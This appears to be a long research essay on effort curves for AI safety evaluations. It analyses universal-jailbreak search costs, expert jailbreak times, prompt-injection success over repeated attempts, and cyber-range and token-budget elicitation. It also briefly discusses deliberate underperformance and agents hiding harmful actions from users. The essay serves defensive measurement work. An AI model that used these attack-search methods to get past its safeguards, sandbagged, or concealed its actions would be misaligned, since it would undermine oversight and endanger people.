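Providers also have to avoid banning innocent users. If each harmless request has a 0.05% chance of raising an alarm and one alarm leads to a ban, someone who makes 1,000 harmless requests has a 39% chance of being banned. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting before acting on an alarm, since acting on every one is costly when few users are hackers. Banning users only after three alarms lowers the harmless user's risk to about 1.4%. But if we redefine *d* as the chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm, waiting for three alarms also raises the attacker's chance of success with one account from 17% to 42%.

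## How much effort does it take to break the safeguards of current models?

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives the estimated dollar cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models. AISI has measured how many hours its experts need to break safeguards. Anthropic has given attack success rates at several numbers of attempts in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

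### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* covers Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's testers gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Their 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking.

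To avoid running every combination on every request, the testers worked in three stages. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests in that domain, and if it succeeded on at least half of those, on the domain's full list of 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the full list counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage rarely rejects a good jailbreak, since one that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing.

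| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

FAR.AI describes the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold, based on the number of jailbreaks found. That understates the advantage, because the expert's list of combinations was half as long. With the expert's list, the share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok 4.5 (12-fold) and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (26-fold). Someone with the expert's experience would probably break Grok's safeguards in at least one domain with the first combination they tried.

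The testers also gave each model every request ten times without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Fable 5 to none. These are ASR@10 figures for someone who only repeats the same request.

The number of universal jailbreaks may be higher than the table shows. When people checked 600 answers, they found that FAR.AI's automated judges had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. In biology, the judges missed a third of the successes. If they missed a third for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same judges recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on an older model, Grok 4.3. But missed successes may partly explain why the random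 search found no universal biology jailbreaks on any of the four newer models.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, because they take far more resources to run. Adaptive attacks can be especially useful against well-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Anthropic's adaptive attacker succeeded on 5.4% of hacking tasks against Fable 5, so finding no universal jailbreak doesn't mean the model never gives harmful help.

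### The cost formula

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. FAR.AI also wanted to know what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would pay. Its formula assumes that the attacker goes through the combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least four attempts succeed, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops searching when a combination passes the longer test. The expected cost is

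price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations per success × redundancy

The price of an attempt depends on how many tokens it uses and what the provider charges for them. The formula averages over all the combinations.

The average number of attempts per combination is 8 + 95*s*, where *s* is the share of combinations that pass the eight-request screen. If 10% pass, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103. The attacker needs 103 attempts to give a jailbreak that works 85% of the time an 80% chance of passing, while giving one that works 75% of the time only a 5% chance. Telling a success rate of 80% from one of 75% with the same confidence would take 441 attempts.

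FAR.AI estimates each combination's chance of passing both tests, then divides the number of combinations by the sum of those chances to get the number of combinations per success. It lowers the success rates of borderline combinations before calculating their chances on the longer test, so a combination that worked on exactly 75% of requests counts as just over a third of a jailbreak.

The redundancy factor increases the effort estimate when the successful combinations of techniques are similar. FAR.AI measures the similarity of two combinations by dividing the number of techniques they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques that appear in every combination. For ten equally promising jailbreaks, the factor is 1 if they have nothing in common and 10 if they are all the same. If every pair has a similarity of one fifth, the factor is 2.8.

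Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 is a universal jailbreak and the redundancy factor is 2.8. The expected cost is then $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2.8, or $49.

The redundancy factor is hard to justify for the attacker that FAR.AI describes. If 20 of 1,000 combinations work, someone who tries them in random order will need about 50 tries on average to find the first, whether or not the 20 resemble each other. Resemblance matters more after the attacker has found a jailbreak, because a single patch may stop all the similar ones, so the weakness may not last as long.

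### Why Grok's safeguards cost $24 or $206 to break

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the price of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards against hacking, while the table in the full report gives $206. The $24 appears to be a simple average, like the $58, but covering only one domain. The $206 comes from the formula, which adds the cost of a longer final test, discounts borderline jailbreaks and adjusts for redundancy. The full report also gives a price of $954 for an attacker who skips the eight-request screen and runs every combination 103 times.

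Each jailbreak costs roughly $24 in a large search, which is the relevant figure for a group that wants to collect as many as possible. Someone who wants a single jailbreak and needs it to be reliable would do better to budget $206. Both figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they leave out the work of building it.

One domain costs $24 while the price for all five together is $58 because a jailbreak that works in three domains counts once in each domain's average but only once in the overall average. The launch statement wrongly describes the $58 attack as working across every domain tested. To count towards that figure, a jailbreak only had to be universal in one domain, and none of the random combinations was universal for biology on Grok 4.5.

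The ranking of the models is much more reliable than the prices. FAR.AI recalculated the median price across the five domains with different screens. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was $393 with a screen of eight requests, $323 with a screen of one request, and about $3,300 with no screen. Grok 4.5 was cheaper to break than Gemini at every setting, and the other two models stayed above the highest price the test could measure.

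### What it means to find nothing

When a search finds no jailbreak, the sum of the weights is close to zero and the formula gives no usable price. The result is censored, but it still limits how common working jailbreaks can be. If each combination has a chance *p* of working, the chance that *n* of them all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

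By the rule of three, if none of *n* independent trials succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. Finding no universal jailbreak among 1,000 random combinations therefore puts the limit at about 0.3%. But at that limit, up to about 300,000 of the 100 million possible combinations could still work.

A rate of 0.3% means an attacker has to try about 334 combinations on average. FAR.AI puts this limit into its formula and reports a cost of "more than $14,200" for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* explains this as 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much if a universal jailbreak exists. That is too strong, because the limit applies to the average cost and some attackers will be lucky. If the true rate were exactly 0.3%, about one attacker in ten would find a jailbreak for under $1,420,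 and 63% would for under $14,200. The figure also applies only to random searches through these 67 techniques. An attacker with a better method or a copied jailbreak could pay far less.

FAR.AI's calculation of the $14,200 limit also has a problem. The figure is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5, although the formula is supposed to use each model's own price per attempt. It is also the same with and without the eight-request screen, even though the screen cut the estimated cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the chemical domain from about $3,300 to $307. If almost no combinations pass the screen, the attacker makes about eight attempts on each instead of 103, so the limit should be about 13 times lower. If $14,200 is right without the screen, the limit with it would be about $1,100.

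This weakens FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold. That claim compares $14,200 with the $58 for Grok 4.5. It is fairer to compare $14,200 with the cost to an attacker who skips the screen, because both figures then assume 103 attempts per combination. That attacker would pay $719 to $954 in the four domains where Grok's safeguards failed, so $14,200 is 15 to 20 times as much. The true gap could be far larger, since nobody knows what a universal jailbreak for the other two models would cost.

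We can avoid the problems with the dollar figures by using the same results to draw an effort curve. The table below shows the chance that an attacker trying random combinations will have found at least one universal jailbreak, in any domain.

| Combinations tried | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (95% upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 48% | 17% | 3% |
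| 50 | 96% | 60% | 14% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 84% | 26% |

After ten combinations, all the models are clearly different except the last two. After 100, the test can't rule out a chance of success as high as 26%, even against the strongest models. Lowering that upper limit to 3% would take a search about ten times as large that also found nothing.

### Expert hours at AISI

AISI reports that an expert red-teamer took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another, with the two models released six months apart. To count, the jailbreak had to make the model comply with a high share of harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. Compliance alone doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. But AISI says of its universal jailbreaks in general that the answers are nearly as accurate as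 those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

The two times don't measure quite the same work. The ten minutes leave out the time someone else spent discovering the public weakness, while the seven hours include inventing a new attack. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack.

Each time also comes from a single successful search, and how long a search takes depends heavily on luck. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any minute of the search, however long it has already gone on, a 40-fold difference between two single searches is compatible with average times that differ by any factor from just over 1 to more than 1,000. The second model was probably harder to break, especially since the known attack was no longer enough, but "40 times harder" is much too precise.

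In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at the end of 2025, AISI's Xander Davies reported that some of the latest models from different developers took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours (Davies, 2025). For one model, the team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request. This gap was almost as large as the gap between the two models released six months apart. A developer that quotes only its time for biological misuse could give a very misleading impression of how well its other safeguards work.

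Davies called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. One difficulty is that the attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time the defences got better, so an hour of their work probably achieves more than it used to. If so, comparing hours across several years understates how much the safeguards have improved.

Each of AISI's times measures how long one search took to succeed. A curve would show what share of experts had found a universal jailbreak after one hour, five hours, 20 hours and so on. Plotting one would require many experts to attack the same version of a model separately. This would be expensive, but it would show whether a seven-hour result was typical or whether one expert in ten could do the same in 30 minutes.

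### Prompt injection over repeated attempts

Anthropic's system cards come closer to a curve in their tests of prompt injection, which hides instructions in material a model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan for three different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported later figures.

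| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, the same with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

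The three figures for Opus 4.5 make a rough curve, which shows that some targets must have been much more resistant than others. The average success rate alone could not show this. If every target had the same 4.7% chance of failing on each attempt, the attack would have succeeded on more than 99% of them after 100 attempts, but it succeeded on only 63%. Going from ten attempts to 100 reduced the share of targets still unbroken from 66% to 37%. If another tenfold increase reduced it by the same factor, the attack would succeed on about 79% of targets after 1,000 attempts, though three points are very little to base a forecast on.

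The two figures for Opus 4.6 without safeguards don't show how quickly the success rate rose. It might have reached 70% by the tenth attempt or climbed slowly until the 200th, and the difference matters to a company that can cut off an attacker after 20 attempts. The figures also don't show how much extra work the safeguards create. The safeguards lowered the success rate at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, but a defender would also want to know how many attempts it took to reach 57.1% without them. If it took 20, the safeguards multiplied the attacker's work by ten, whereas if it took 100, they only doubled it.

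Each of the later figures covers only one number of attempts. Opus 5's 2.0% is clearly better than Opus 4.8's 5.5% after the same number of attempts, but readers can't tell whether the gap would widen or close after 100 attempts. They also can't safely compare either figure with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts, because the tests may have used different attacks and targets. The Decoder also reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable to the same attacks.

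Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reported that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also found that the model was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases.

OpenAI and Google have published less detail. In February 2026, VentureBeat found no attack success rates by number of attempts in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.2 or Google's for Gemini 3. The comparison between developers came from Gray Swan's benchmark instead, where attacks on models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to The Decoder.

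Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from several AI companies and from the British and American government institutes, used a public competition to study attacks that succeeded only if an agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Gray Swan reported that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The competition gave a single success rate for each of 13 models, ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

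These rates are shares of all submitted attempts, including poor ones, so they don't show how many scenarios a persistent attacker could break. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 is about a ninth of its 4.7% on a single attempt in Gray Swan's benchmark, which used attacks that The Decoder called "very strong". The competition required the agent to hide what it had done, which may explain part of the difference. If the organisers recorded the order of the attempts, they could plot how many each participant needed to first succeed in each scenario, with separate curves for the most skilled participants and everyone else.

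## How much does measured dangerous capability depend on the effort spent drawing it out?

In a capability test, the effort is elicitation, the testers' work to draw out what the model can do. The score depends on the tokens, fresh starts, tools, instructions and further training they give the model. Like an attack success rate, the score is therefore one point on an effort curve.

Tools alone can change the result a lot. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and break a task into steps. In its trends report, AISI compared models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built, on a public test of software engineering called SWE-bench. In late 2024 the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in a minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent, so a tester who used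 only a minimal scaffold could have rated a new model below software that people already had. The gap between minimal and better scaffolds later narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds had come to matter less or the test had become too easy.

### Success against tokens

The easiest kind of effort to vary is the number of tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment, published in March 2026, in which AISI and Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers usually allow. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task, and Irregular allowed up to 1,000 turns. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI's agents had a tool that condensed their earlier work as they went.

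In AISI's tests, success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens than newer ones did.

Because of this relationship, high scores take many tokens to measure. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Each doubling of tokens then adds about 5.4 percentage points, so reaching 40% would take about 180 million. The straight line must eventually bend because a success rate can't exceed 100%, but AISI had too few runs to say exactly where the curves level off. It also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

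AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering tests. On one of them, scores kept rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report. But on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI argues that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. An agent that gets no such feedback can spend a long time on a wrong answer without finding out.

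Longer tasks also need more tokens. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would take with the fewest tokens any agent had used to succeed. A task that would take a person ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. But the fit is loose, and AISI has checked it only for software and hacking.

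Testers can use a token budget on one long run or several short ones, and the two are not interchangeable. With short runs, the formulas for repeated attempts apply, and pass@k rises with each new attempt. But if a task takes 30 million tokens of connected work, a dozen runs of 2.5 million tokens use the same total and all stop partway through, and adding more runs of that length doesn't help. A report that gives only the total number of tokens doesn't show how they were divided among runs.

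### Simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges need long runs of this kind. In one, The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a small, weakly defended company network and must complete a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model it tested could finish the attack on fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded a zero for all of them.

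AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* plots the average number of steps each model completed against the tokens it used, up to 100 million. This curve is more informative than a count of completed attacks, which can miss the difference between a model that reliably reaches step 25 and one that stops at step 3. The newest models were still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected them to do better with more, so their scores are lower bounds on what they can do.

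A score of zero can also come from one obstacle early in the task. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model failed to complete Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. It got stuck in the office network, so the test didn't measure its skill with industrial systems. A later version of the same model completed the range in three of ten attempts.

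AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the runs tested only capability.

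| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two newer models both had a 100% success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median time and cost for a successful run were well under half the other model's. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline was a single run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median.

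Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. For GPT-6 Astra, a reader would also want to know how many runs didn't finish and how long they lasted. If a run broke off after 60 hours without a solution, it belongs on the curve as a censored result. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are censored too.

### One model in two setups

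A November 2026 result isolates the effect of setup unusually well, although the test measures general reasoning, not dangerous capability. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes both figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test.

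The model was the same both times, so nearly all of the 29.7-point gap must come from the setup. Someone who saw only the standard score would think the model failed on almost a third of the test. The comparison doesn't show which part of the setup made the difference, because that would require changing one part at a time.

The setup also affects how models rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, which is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's score on that setup but lower than Astra's score on an adapted one. The standard setup treats every model alike, but it may suit some models better than others. Adapting the setup to each model would come closer to measuring what each can do, if testers put equal work into every model.

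### METR's time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, summarises capability as the length of task a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the human working time of tasks on which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the model six runs at each task and fits a curve of the form

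chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's curve shows success falling as tasks get longer, with the limits on tokens and time fixed in advance. An effort curve instead keeps the tasks the same and increases the budget. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

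The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because a model is more reliable on shorter tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that it was about five times shorter, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. If the curve kept that shape, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours and a 99% horizon of under four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

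A 50% horizon also doesn't show how much retrying a task would help. On tasks of roughly GPT-5's horizon, about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could try each task several times would gain mostly on the mixed third.

Time horizons rose with effort when AISI applied METR's method to hacking tasks at two token budgets. For one recent model, the 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours.

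The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be. AISI had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens, because newer models made better use of the extra budget. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three.

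AISI chose the low limit to keep results comparable over time. Without a limit, the best models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved five of the six longest tasks in every run under the limit, and solved the sixth in every run once AISI removed the limit. The 14-hour figure also calls for caution, because it exceeds the length of the suite's longest task, which would take an expert 12 hours.

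METR's estimates have hit the same ceiling. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it has only estimated how long a person would take. When it added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

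Choices in the analysis matter more as models approach the ceiling. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

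### Further training as effort

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a test of the model as released may understate how dangerous it could become. The effort spent on further training can be measured by the number of training steps (each step adjusts the model's weights a little), the amount of training text or the cost of computing. An effort curve plots the model's score on dangerous tasks against one of these measures.

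O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of resistance in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove text on biological threats, then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on such text. Earlier protections, added after a model's main training, had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training.

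Ten thousand training steps take little computing. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model, or 6 × *N* × *L* in the notation used earlier for FLOPs. For these models, the ten thousand steps come to about 12 billion billion operations, which a single modern data-centre chip can do in about a day or less. Collecting the text would be harder for an attacker. The result is therefore strong evidence that filtering works better than earlier protections, but weaker evidence that it would stop a group prepared to spend thousands of dollars.

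The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. A curve over training steps alone would not show this, because an attacker who gives the model a search tool may not need to train it.

Further training on good answers might also reveal an ability that a model is deliberately holding back, which a larger token budget won't do. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when told to, although its trends report found no evidence of models doing so spontaneously.

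### What developers disclose about elicitation

Readers can judge a low score only if they know how hard the testers tried. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capability. Under its section on elicitation, developers should report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Other items cover the number of runs and results under alternative conditions.

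Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, but none gave full details of elicitation for any test or specified what result would have shown its conclusions to be wrong. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items, the Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

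The o3 report illustrates how a seemingly minor choice of answer format can hide a gain in capability. OpenAI used a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer from a list, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on the version it recommends, which requires identifying every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the two. More effort from the testers wouldn't necessarily have solved this, since a test also has to leave room for a better model to score higher.

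All three reports came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard has changed what developers disclose. STREAM also covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could fully comply by describing a low-effort test well. It doesn't require an effort curve, but a developer could use the item on alternative conditions to report scores at three or four token budgets. AISI similarly asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. Where publishing elicitation details would help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent body, which can then vouch for them in the published report.

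### Would a real attacker try as hard?

Scores can also exaggerate the danger if testers try harder than any real attacker would. AISI's staff have experience with many models, build custom scaffolds and can fail repeatedly without consequences. In The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in an undefended network. A criminal would first have to get in, and each failed attempt might alert someone. AISI also tests with safeguards off, while most attackers would have to find a jailbreak or settle for an open-weight model.

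This is a good objection to treating a maximum-effort score as a forecast of what attackers will do, but a much weaker argument for small token budgets, because tokens are one of the few things in these tests that almost anyone can buy. AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 each on average at 50 million tokens. The novice attacker that Clymer and colleagues define has just under $30,000, which could pay for more than 170 median solves of Zero Energy, but lacks access to the model without its safeguards.

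Testers also work under limits that attackers don't face. AISI had from 10 to 13 November to test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but attackers can work on a released model for months, copy each other's scaffolds and wait for prices to fall. Developers sometimes allow for this by adding a safety margin to the measured score. With a curve, a reader who thinks AISI's largest budget is unrealistic can look at the result for a smaller one. Testers could also report separate results for other kinds of help, such as with and without a foothold in the network, or with a public scaffold and with their own.

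## What are the objections to curves, and do they hold?

Most objections to effort curves also apply to single scores, so we need to know whether reporting a curve makes each problem better or worse.

### A curve describes a whole test

An effort curve depends on the attack, the judge and the list of requests as well as on the model, so two equally safe models can have different curves if any of the other three differs between their tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this condition, however many patients it had. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate measures its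 quantity accurately. To check either condition, readers need to know what counts as a success, which kinds of harmful request the list represents, and what resources the attacker has.

Published success rates for different attacks often can't be meaningfully compared because the attacks had different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study in which an attack that varies the model's sampling settings had a success rate of 89%, while GCG had 31%. The first attack counted as successful on a request if any of 392 answers succeeded, while GCG had only one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 answers is 98%.

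They also sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open model, 50 times each without any jailbreak. At a high temperature, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. In an earlier study that allowed about as many attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone may explain much of what those jailbreaks achieved.

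Curves make this mistake easier to avoid, because a reader can compare the two attacks after the same number of attempts, whether that is one or 392. Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate, unless one attack is better on every measure.

Equal numbers of attempts still don't guarantee a fair comparison. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) allowed two attacks on the small model Vicuna-7B up to five answers per request. DeepInception, which wraps a request in layers of fiction, went from one answer to five, and its ASR rose from 32% to 66%. The other attack, which keeps rewording the request, went from up to 25 answers across five separate searches to up to five answers in one search, and its ASR fell from 64% to 16%. Because the number of searches also changed, the experiment can't show how much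 the number of answers mattered.

Plotting a curve does not make an evaluation a more valid measure of harm. One of the "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. Trying such requests more often raises the curve without showing that the model is dangerous.

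A judge's errors can also differ between models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge correctly classifies about 80% of each model's answers. If it tends to overrate the harm in one model's answers and underrate it in the other's, the measured rates could be 60% and 46%.

Even small software choices affect the measured attack success rate. When Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on details such as prompt format and the model's numerical precision. Without the system prompt, it was 47%.

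The objection is therefore correct, and calling a curve "the effort curve of Model A" is an overstatement. But the objection is not a reason to prefer a single score, which depends on all the same choices and also on one particular budget.

### The best attack is unknown

Testers can only plot the attacks they try, so a curve is only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve.

A determined attacker can succeed far more often than a developer's test suggests. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences whose original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power. They kept revising their own attacks in response to the results, and checked the successes by hand. Against one defence, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%.

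Curves would not have prevented the original mistake. Repeating the old attacks might have produced a long, flat curve, which looks more reassuring than a single low number.

Automated attacks don't set the upper limit on attack success either. Against some of the defences, an automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the more than 500 participants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. This doesn't show that people are more efficient, since the competition took far more human effort than the search.

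Nasr and colleagues deliberately leave effort out and assume an attacker with plenty of computing, because they want to know whether a defence works at all. They argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can beat in 24 hours isn't secure in the way that good cryptography is. This is a reasonable standard for inventors who present a defence as robust. But a company that is about to release a model, and expects someone to break its safeguards eventually, needs to know how much effort that would take. Needing a day of cluster time is an obstacle for some attackers, at least until somebody publishes the result.

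An unknown attack can also change how models rank against each other. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. It also resists other attacks that try to make a model begin its answer with a set phrase, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR's reworded requests. A test that used only GCG could rank R2D2 above a model that is harder to break by other means.

Testers can narrow the gap by plotting several attacks, including one designed around the safeguards they are testing and one carried out by skilled people. The highest curve at each budget is the best available estimate of the danger. Extending a curve to larger budgets doesn't help, because it only predicts how well the same attack would do with more effort.

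Because of this objection, a low curve can't prove that a model is safe. Evidence of danger still holds, since if testers broke a model for $300, a better attack could only lower that cost.

### Judge errors add up

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of its answers. If these errors are independent, they add up over repeated attempts just as real failures would, and the model appears to fail on 5% of requests after ten attempts, 39% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. To keep false failures to 1% of requests after 100 attempts, the judge could wrongly flag only one answer in 10,000.

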